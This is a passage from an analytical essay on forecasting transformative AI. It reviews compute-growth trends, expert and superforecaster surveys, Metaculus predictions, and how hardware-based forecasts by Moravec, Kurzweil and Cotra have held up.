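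Forecasting competitions give damping some support. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison on 1,001 real series in which statistical forecasts that damped the trend did better than undamped ones at longer horizons. They also cite a later comparison on 3,003 series that confirmed the result. But these results are averages over many kinds of series, and the undamped forecasts continued straight lines rather than exponentials, so they may not apply to price-performance, which has kept growing exponentially for decades.

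Modest damping can delay a forecast date by years. At a steady 0.7 OOM a year, training compute would take 7.6 years to close the 5.3-OOM gap between Grok 4 and the central requirement in Epoch AI's framework. If each year's growth in OOMs is 10% smaller than the last, closing the gap takes about 13 years, and total growth never exceeds 7 OOMs. A forecaster can't determine whether 10% is right from a general habit of damping. Limits on spending, chip supply and construction are better evidence. If she lowers her growth forecast because trends usually fade, and then again because of those limits, she has probably counted the same slowdown twice.

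### Applying the experiments to AI timelines

The experiments apply most directly to people who look at compute figures and estimate growth without calculating. They may well expect too little growth, especially from scattered points on a linear axis, and may be too sure of their estimates. The experiments apply less directly to professional forecasters, because working with a spreadsheet and a logarithmic chart is very different from answering as a student with 20 seconds.

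A casual reader who underestimates growth in compute will expect TAI too late, but the same bias can also make a forecast too early, because costs compound too. If a training run costs $1 billion and the price rises 3.5-fold a year, a run five years later costs about $525 billion. Someone who uses 40% of the exponent would guess about $12 billion and conclude that companies could easily keep going.

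The laboratory tasks also had a correct answer that depended only on the curve. Forecasting a timeline requires a further judgement about what a value on the curve means. Two people can correctly calculate that five more years of fivefold annual growth after Grok 4 would bring training runs to about 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP, just past Cotra's short-horizon anchor, and still disagree about whether that is enough for TAI. Better axes, doubling times or arithmetic would not narrow that disagreement.

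When a forecast of compute seems low, as some did in a 2022 tournament, the forecaster may have misjudged how fast exponential growth compounds, or she may have expected growth to slow. To tell which, it would help to ask her first how much compute there would be if growth continued at its present rate, which has a correct answer, and then how likely she thinks it is to continue at that rate.

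## What surveyed experts and tournament forecasters did with compute trends

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group of forecasters how much companies would spend on computation, how cheap it would become and when advanced AI would arrive. The forecasters also wrote down their reasons, which helps show whether low forecasts came from bad arithmetic or from expecting growth to slow.

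The institute called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters, whose excellent records came mostly from shorter-range questions about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biosecurity and related risks. From June to October they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer, which may have discouraged unusual answers.

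### Low forecasts for spending

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compared the superforecasters' median answers with the figures in Cotra's model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered these questions.

| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 |
| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
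| Computation per dollar | 7×10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 | 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute requirement | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years |

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run so far was already above the forecast of $35 million, though it was less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. Chips also delivered more computation per dollar than the top of the superforecasters' 90% interval.

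Their longer-range forecasts were even further below the trend. If spending doubled every 8.4 years, it would rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for training costs, the same increase takes 1.7 years. Multiplying spending by computation per dollar puts the largest training run at about 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, growing by 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. On those figures, no training run would have used as much compute as Grok 4's until about 2036, but xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions and uses retail prices, which are higher than big companies pay. But even if those companies got three times as much computation per dollar, a run of that size would not have happened until about 2032.

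The teams' written arguments suggest several causes. Many forecasters multiplied their estimate of the current cost of a large training run by a modest factor, and some teams thought training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Others expected a slowdown because technology companies were cutting costs, language models were running short of text, or nobody could sustain the recent growth for long. People with higher forecasts tended to work backwards from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects. Some participants used such old data on chip prices that they unknowingly forecast future prices above what buyers were already paying.

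Exponential growth bias was probably not the main problem, since a forecaster who thinks costs have been flat sees no exponential trend to misjudge. The forecasts for algorithms show clearer evidence of trend damping. Hadshar found that forecasters who extended the current rate of improvement ended up above the median, while those at or below the median assumed the rate would fall. Even so, the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, partly because their question covered only ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers can optimize for directly.

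The experts' compute forecasts were closer to Cotra's by around a factor of ten, but only 14 to 21 experts answered, and only five or six of them specialised in AI.

Discussion brought the superforecasters' estimates of AI dates closer together but moved the AI specialists' further apart. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the standard deviation of estimates for the arrival of "advanced AI" fell by 38% among superforecasters during the tournament and rose by 35% among specialists. On a question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the specialists' standard deviation tripled. But only five to nine specialists answered, so one person changing their mind could have caused much of the increase.

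### A model's 35% and a direct answer of 3.75%

Hadshar then ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, keeping Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement. The model gave a probability of about 20% that somebody could afford enough compute for TAI by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. With Cotra's inputs, it gave 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median date with the superforecasters' inputs was about 2090, compared with Cotra's median of 2050 at the time of her report and 2040 after she revised it in 2022.

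After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters directly for the probability of TAI by 2070. Their median answer was 3.75%.

The tournament forecasters may have doubted that compute would be enough. If there is a 35% chance of sufficient compute by 2070, an overall probability of 3.75% implies only an 11% chance of TAI by then given sufficient compute. That would be a very strong version of the missing-ideas objection. Some participants did argue during the tournament that scaling might stop working without new breakthroughs, that generalising to new problems is hard, or that the last stretch of progress would be the hardest. Participants also mentioned wars, deliberate slowdowns and the poor record of earlier AI forecasts, including Kurzweil's. They may also have rejected Cotra's compute requirement, which none of the tournament questions covered.

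Much of the gap comes from the definition of transformative AI. The institute counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. It also asked the same group about AGI, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that changes the world just as profoundly, and the median answer was 13% by 2070. That is lower than the model's figure by a factor of 2.7, and the group's probability for transformative AI is lower again by a factor of 3.5. Many superforecasters evidently doubted that even AI able to do everybody's job would make the economy grow that fast. Trends in training compute have little bearing on that doubt, which is about economics.

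Some of the answers also contradict each other. The superforecasters' median probability of the same 15% jump was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and the experts' was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. Any jump by 2070 would also count as a jump by 2100, so at least some participants must have been inconsistent. In the same survey, 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it a probability of 50% or more by 2070. Participants probably thought less about these answers because the institute offered no reward for accuracy in this survey and they did not discuss their answers.

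The superforecasters' answers in the tournament itself were much closer to the model's. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2100, compared with the model's 20% and 60%. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Advanced AI here meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Around 30 superforecasters answered the tournament questions and 78 answered the later survey, so some of the difference between the two sets of answers may come from who took part. Even so, the 3.75% figure does not represent the superforecasters' view of advanced AI in general.

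If the 3.75% did reflect an 11% chance of TAI given enough compute, correcting the low compute forecasts would have raised it to only about 8%. This correction raises the probability of enough compute from 35% to 78%, Cotra's figure for 2100.

### What researchers credit for past progress

AI researchers have more experience with the technology than most superforecasters, though not necessarily more skill at forecasting. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. One question covered five inputs to AI progress: cheaper computing, funding, training data, researchers' effort and better algorithms. Participants estimated how much slower progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of one input had been available.

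On average, participants thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less research effort or less algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly similar, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

The even spread is weaker evidence against a hardware-based view than it seems. Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which this survey counts as funding, so a researcher who attributes nearly all progress to compute would split the credit between two inputs. The inputs also depend on each other, as hardware and software did in the chess example. If progress needs all five, halving any one of them would slow it a lot.

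Cheaper computing's first-place ranking also doesn't show that it mattered most. For that input, participants had to imagine the cost falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a dollar buys about 17 times as much computation after ten years, but only about four times as much if progress is halved on that scale. Participants who worked this out were therefore imagining about a quarter of the computation per dollar, but half of the funding.

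Some people probably misread the question. Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and an answer of 100% means that halving a single input would have eliminated a decade of AI progress. The remaining answers also varied widely. The result suggests that researchers considered several inputs important, but it can't support precise estimates of each input's share.

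The news site Cybernews asked more directly about missing ideas in a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In the same poll, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, for a total of 66%. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the researchers must have thought that AGI needed a breakthrough and also that it already existed or would arrive within five years. The poll is small, but it confirms that researchers who think a breakthrough is needed don't necessarily expect AGI to be far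 off.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" in four surveys since 2016. They define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is demanding enough that AI could transform the economy before meeting it. Each participant gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fit a curve to them. They then average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can differ from the median participant's date.

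The 2016, 2022 and 2023 figures below come from the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, and the figures used here from that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years away | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
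|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last column shows how much the wording of the question matters. In all four surveys, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every occupation were more than half a century later than their forecasts for every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that participants asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Another is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

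The answers to the fourth survey are also more than 18 months older than its publication date. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 people in the final analysis. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts drew its sample from venues where those companies now publish less.

### Chatbots and steady growth

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 150-fold if it doubled every ten months, or about 4,000-fold if it doubled every six. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year. It then moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. During that time, companies released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several competing chatbots, while training compute probably grew only about sixfold. Products that people can see and use seem to change researchers'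 minds much more than steady growth in compute does.

The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but the dates given by participants from the original two and from the other four differed by only about three months. A change in question format can't explain the jump either, because in both years half of the participants gave the probability of arrival by certain years, and the other half gave the year by which they expected a certain probability. In 2023, people who gave probabilities put a 50% chance 34 years away, and those who gave years put it 17 years away, but even 34 years is shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

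Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues trimmed extreme answers and found that, among people who gave years, the average predicted wait fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4. The shift therefore seems real, although there is little reason to trust the absolute dates.

If chatbots caused the shift in forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, forecasts for the tasks that chatbots do should have changed most. Some evidence supports this. The expected wait for AI to write a best-selling novel or story fell by about six years, while forecasts for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and proving publishable mathematical theorems showed no clear change. But the wait for a two-legged robot to beat humans in a five-kilometre race also fell, by 3.5 years, and chatbots had little to do with that. With 32 tasks, one or two would probably show a significant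 change by chance alone. Across all of them, forecasts shifted by an average of only one year, much less than for high-level machine intelligence.

Even if the products did cause the change, researchers may have expected the growth in compute and still been surprised by GPT-4, which was evidence of what that compute could achieve. But ChatGPT used a model only modestly better than ones researchers could already try in mid-2022. If ChatGPT changed their minds, they had probably been underrating existing evidence, much as Carlsmith thinks he did. Two well-publicised open letters about the dangers of AI also appeared between the surveys, so public attention changed along with the technology.

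An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask people for a date, show a random half of them a chart of training compute and the others an unrelated chart, and ask everyone again. It would help to ask beforehand how much growth each person expected, because only those who expected less than the chart shows should change their dates. The METR and Forecasting Research Institute pilot survey came close to this design, but its questions were about hypothetical evidence of what AI can do, so it is of little use for learning how people respond to hardware.

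### A panel that answered twice

The surveys of researchers draw a new sample each time, so they can't show whether individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that repeatedly questions the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

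*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

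One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so the 74% could include people who changed their minds quite a lot. The small average shift is still reasonable, because AI progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to its established rate over those nine months. Experts and superforecasters both moved upwards on average, which suggests they had expected slightly less progress than they saw.

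The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate. The best measured value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all the growth that experts expected by December had already happened.

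Their forecast would have been reasonable if they had relied on METR's long-run trend. At the average rate since 2019 for the 50% version, a doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.7 hours by the end of the year. At the faster rate that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for the 80% version, a doubling every 4.2 months, it would have reached about 6 hours. The experts may have expected the recent trend to slow, or may have doubted that progress had really sped up.

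Damping is the more likely explanation for the experts' longer forecast. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, AI would get there in August 2027 even at the slow doubling time of 196 days. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. So the experts expected slower progress than the superforecasters, the reverse of the 2022 tournament.

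The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, their median year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition. With the other 20% included, the experts' overall probability reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

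### Metaculus

Participants on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, have given earlier dates than either the researchers or the tournament superforecasters. On 31 October 2022, when the tournament ended, the site's median was 2028 for a weaker form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

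The date for the stronger system therefore moved about eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025, and then moved about one year later. The date for the weaker one was almost the same in July 2026 as in October 2022, although training compute had grown several-hundredfold if it kept to its fivefold annual rate. Forecasters could have accounted for this growth and still given the same date, if they expected it and progress went roughly as planned. Their expected wait fell from about six years in 2022 to about two in 2026. Some of the movement in the dates may also come from different people answering at different times.

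*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, found that prediction markets and compute-based models both had central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of researchers then available gave 2047. The markets and models probably don't support a date in the 2030s independently, since many people who forecast AI on prediction markets have read the models. The fourth survey of researchers has since narrowed the gap by giving a date of 2042.

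## How hardware-based forecasts have turned out

Transformative AI has not arrived, and some forecasts have already failed because their dates have passed. Others rest on assumptions about chips, spending and algorithms that people can check years before the predicted date.

Forecasters have often been better at predicting hardware than at predicting what it would make possible. In 1950, Alan Turing forecast how much memory computers would have by 2000 and predicted that one would be able to fool 30% of questioners in a five-minute text conversation by the same year. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten rates the memory forecast as pretty accurate but thinks the conversation forecast came true only in 2013.

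### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10¹³ operations per second. If computing kept getting cheaper at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Hardware reached the performance Moravec thought necessary, at the prices he specified, before both of his dates. Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost roughly $30,000, so $1,000 bought about 3×10¹³, three times his requirement and seven years early. Assuming performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, $10 million would have bought more than 6×10¹⁵ operations a second in 2009. These figures count low-precision operations on a specialised chip, but even if the 2009 figure is a hundred times too high, Moravec's supercomputer was affordable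 before 2010.

Whether Moravec's forecast for human-level AI failed depends on which date he gave. Yudkowsky's dialogue uses 2010, when Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain. Several readers went back to Moravec's book and disagreed. Its heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028, though one reader thought it might refer only to hardware. The book also describes a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, with reasoning far better than a human's and senses and movements about as good. One defender adds that Moravec thought AI progress depended on the computing power most researchers had, usually that of a personal computer.

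Moravec seems to have meant the later date, which hasn't arrived yet. But his threshold of 10¹³ operations a second has held up badly whichever date he meant, because computers passed it long ago without becoming humanlike. A list of past forecasts in the Astral Codex Ten discussion, apparently by Alexander, faults Moravec for overlooking the difference between running a trained system and training it, which takes far more computation. That difference doesn't fully explain the failure. Running at 10¹³ operations a second for the 10⁹ seconds of a childhood takes 10²² operations, and OpenAI used about 30 times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020.

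Kurzweil expected computing to get cheaper faster than it did. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he estimated that the brain performs 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2020. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 1/600 of that. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, $1,000 will reach the predicted level in around 2039.

He also expected a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that the singularity, his term for the point where machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, would come in 2045. Neither date has passed. If a machine passes his test in 2029, his date will be right, but not for the reason he gave. The machine would arrive about ten years before its computing power costs $1,000, largely because developers now spend billions of dollars rather than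 thousands.

### What Cotra's forecast got right

Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and had a median of 2052, so it is too early to judge her dates. Her inputs are easier to check, and her clearest success was on spending. A reader of Alexander's essay recalls thinking at the time that she had confused venture capital with the debt markets, which he thought would have to lend money on the scale she imagined. He now says she was right.

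In the same discussion, Alexander says that Cotra predicted the size of 2025's largest training run almost exactly, which is a little generous. A run costing $1 billion at her forecast price of 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar would use 3.8×10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times as much as Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, that is an error of about 15 months. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who made their forecasts two years after Cotra, were too low by a factor of about 16.

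Developers have also begun to test Ajeya Cotra's compute requirements. Her lifetime anchor put the requirement at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 used 500 times that without transforming the economy. She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, so its failure has little effect on her overall forecast. Her short-horizon anchor, which has 20% of the weight, is 10³⁰ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A training run about ten months later would reach the anchor if compute and algorithms both stayed on trend. However, each anchor is the middle of a wide distribution, so passing it rules out only part of that distribution.

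### Crox's report card

John Crox's 2025 review checked Davidson's version of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data and found a large error in the growth rate of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten applies his findings to both models. They projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which the models assumed would improve by 30% a year but Epoch AI estimates improved by 200%. The models were close on spending and chip prices but didn't account for training runs getting longer.

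Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about 12 OOMs. The date formula shows how much each correction matters.

| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to close a 12-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 3.6× | 21.6 years |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold | 4.7× | 18.0 years |
| Algorithms improve 3.0-fold a year | 8.3× | 13.0 years |
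| All rates as Epoch AI measured them | 10.7× | 11.7 years |

Counted from 2020, the wait ends in about 2032 with all the corrections, compared with about 2042 originally. Correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes 8.6 of those 9.9 years. Cotra's median was ten years later than the original date, mainly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

The second row uses the rate that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition. They also reported that software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months over two decades. Cotra started from the image recognition rate but chose a slower one, because researchers could directly optimise for narrow tests like these but not for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. She also thought that such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

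Those were sensible reasons to expect slower progress, but they account for less than half of the error. If she had used the measured rate unchanged, the wait would have been 18 years, still five years longer than with Epoch AI's algorithmic rate. Alexander thinks the main problem was that matching AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already made most of the easy gains on it. When a reader asked whether progress on harder targets would slow in the same way, Alexander wasn't sure. He expects diminishing returns in making any given level of AI cheaper, but not necessarily in improving the best systems.

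The corrected rate is also uncertain. Threefold a year is a central estimate, and the 95% range in the best-known study goes as low as 1.5-fold. At 1.5-fold a year, with physical compute growing as measured, the 12-OOM gap would take 16.4 years to close, and about half of the apparent error would disappear.

### From 2040 to 2030

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes to the model, only one of which concerned growth rates.

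The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement because he guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated, in work published by Open Philanthropy, that going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them takes 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and he allowed another 2 for going from 1% to 20%. Counting up from 2.5%, Crox put the requirement at 2×10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, instead of the model's original 10³⁶.

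That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. The two changes together moved it to late 2028, and Crox's average across a range of scenarios that allow for growth to slow was 2030. So about half of the revision came from measured growth and half from his estimate of what current AI could do, which he admits is hard to support with data. If AI could automate only 1% of research tasks in 2024 and the remaining tasks were harder than Davidson thought, the requirement would return to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

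This weakens Alexander's claim that correcting the algorithmic rate would have brought the forecast very close to today's views. The claim holds for a fixed gap of 12 orders of magnitude, but in Davidson's model, a forecaster who corrected every growth rate and kept the original requirement would still predict a date about four years later than Crox.

### Good method or hidden ignorance

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but that one badly estimated number made the result wrong. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from increases in effective compute, as Cotra assumed, and critics who expected smooth trends to break down have mostly been wrong so far.

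One critic of his essay thinks the method itself was at fault. Multiplying rough guesses, as Cotra did, works well when each guess is only slightly wrong, because some of the errors cancel. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the typical error in their product is 0.3 × √5, or 0.67 orders of magnitude, which is less than a factor of five. But if the forecaster has no idea what one of the numbers is, as the critic thinks is the case for the compute requirement, the product can be wrong by any amount, however careful the other four guesses are.

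Alexander had argued that the odder anchors did no harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the model gives almost the same answer without them. The critic replies by imagining an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a low estimate that assumes the Second Coming and a high one that assumes aliens arrive with better technology. These estimates also cancel out, but the critic argues that nobody would trust the forecast.

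The analogy is a good warning about the anchors, but it doesn't apply to the whole model. Cotra used a different kind of reasoning to forecast spending and chip prices, and those forecasts have been fairly accurate. The critic's objection is strongest against the estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires, which is the least tested part of the model.

The critic also says that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra wrong, and that final accuracy is all that matters. By that standard, it is too early to say who was right. Alexander judges Cotra's median against current opinion, which he says ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the critic does much the same. If transformative AI arrived in 2048, Cotra's original median would be more accurate than most of the corrections to it.

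It is too early to score these forecasts fairly. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, when Cotra gave it 10%. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favour that forecaster by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Cotra by 1.8 to 1 (90 to 50). Some forecasts of very early arrival have already failed, which counts slightly in her favour. For example, the list on Astral Codex Ten suggests that around 2019 Dario Amodei privately expected AGI in about 2022, although its author admits to having no access to his reasoning.

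### Test-time compute

The critic's best evidence against smooth trends is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering a question. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, so users could get better results without a larger model. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used well under ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, much of the recent progress came from a change that Cotra's model did not account for.

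Alexander agrees that progress sped up in 2024, but he doesn't think the change was big enough to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had seemed to predict. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly the sort of change he had meant. He says he discussed it in the 2010s with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano hoped developers would stick to training models to imitate people, while Yudkowsky expected developers to reward chains of reasoning that reached the right answer. Yudkowsky left this out of his 2021 dialogue partly because he didn't want to draw attention to it.

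Nobody can give full credit for a prediction that its author kept private. The published dialogue warned that developers would use computing power in ways Cotra couldn't foresee, but many other outcomes would also have fitted that warning.

Yudkowsky also points out that his published claim was narrower than Alexander had thought. He had written that even a fairly small advance within deep learning would break Cotra's calculation if it cut costs faster than halving them every two years. Alexander said he had read this as a stronger claim and slightly edited that part of his essay, and Yudkowsky blamed his own writing for the confusion. A threefold improvement each year halves costs in under eight months, so ordinary algorithmic progress was enough to break the calculation by the standard in the dialogue. Alexander and Yudkowsky are therefore partly describing the same mistake, though Alexander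 calls it a wrong value for one input and Yudkowsky says nobody had grounds for choosing any value.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. Over the nearly two and a half years to September 2026, that adds up to roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) links the acceleration to reasoning models, but other things changed over the same period, so two years is probably an upper estimate for the effect of reasoning models.

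As one of Cotra's defenders pointed out, a gain of two years is small compared with the 22 years between medians of 2052 and 2030. The defender added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep extending it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic suggested in early 2025 that they couldn't keep expanding this kind of training at the same rate. If the gain was a one-time step, Alexander is right that it hardly matters on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude.

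But if it raised the rate of progress permanently, it would nearly halve the remaining wait. So far, the index has kept rising at the faster rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That is some evidence for a lasting change, though that period covers only a little over a year.

### Social pressure

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, whom another reader identifies as the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggests a different explanation: the opinions of people around Cotra may have largely determined her answer in advance. If she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter describes this as the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not as dishonesty.

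The main evidence is how Cotra later changed her mind. In 2022, when she moved her median forecast to an earlier date, she wrote that the change came largely from thinking more and talking to people, "rather than updates from events in the world". That process doesn't explain why her date moved in the same direction as everybody else's.

Alexander replied that he had become less convinced of this explanation as he looked into it. Hernandez and Brown's paper was essentially the only usable study of algorithmic progress in 2020, so Cotra couldn't have chosen a very different figure. The commenter answered that her 2022 update made about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020, a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date without better data on algorithms.

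That answer shows that Cotra had choices, but it doesn't show that social pressure determined them. The timing also counts against the objection, because she revised her forecast before ChatGPT changed public opinion. The commenter concedes that the hypothesis is hard to disprove, and another participant says that guessing at people's motives has often misled him. Still, readers do exert such pressure. One of Cotra's admirers wrote that if she had been right about algorithms in 2020, he wouldn't have believed her and would have trusted the whole report less.

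### Schneider-Joseph's starting point

David Schneider-Joseph, another commenter, attributed the model's error to its starting point rather than its growth rate. By his account, Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this estimate partly on how other technology compares with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Alexander's summary of her report mentions a smaller gap, a factor of ten.

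Those comparisons contain almost no information about the state of AI in 2020. Schneider-Joseph points out that they would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, even though algorithms improve a great deal over that time. Twenty years of progress comes to 2.3 orders of magnitude at the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, and 9.5 at threefold a year. Correcting the growth rate makes this problem worse, because a margin of one order of magnitude becomes less believable the faster algorithms improve.

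Alexander answered that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, and that this comparison should depend more on how good the systems were at the time. He still highlighted the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it.

If Schneider-Joseph is right, a model with the correct growth rate could still give a date that is much too early or much too late. A given error in the starting point moves the date less when growth is faster. An error of 3 orders of magnitude moves it by about three years at 10.7-fold annual growth, compared with more than five years at 3.6-fold. However, faster growth also makes a large error more likely.

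### How forecasters revised their dates

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises Cotra's first revision as a move from about 2050 to about 2040. Her latest view is harder to establish. A reader of Alexander's 2026 essay recalls her saying in a New York Times discussion that AGI was very likely within ten years, with limited effects by 2030. The reader's own guess is that this implies a date between 2033 and 2035.

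Her report also changed other people's forecasts, sometimes by more than it changed her own. One commenter, probably Kokotajlo, says that reading it was a main reason he moved his forecast from about 2050 to about 2030. He kept her framework but replaced some of her values with his own. He had no information about hardware that she lacked, and mostly disagreed with her about the requirement in the date formula.

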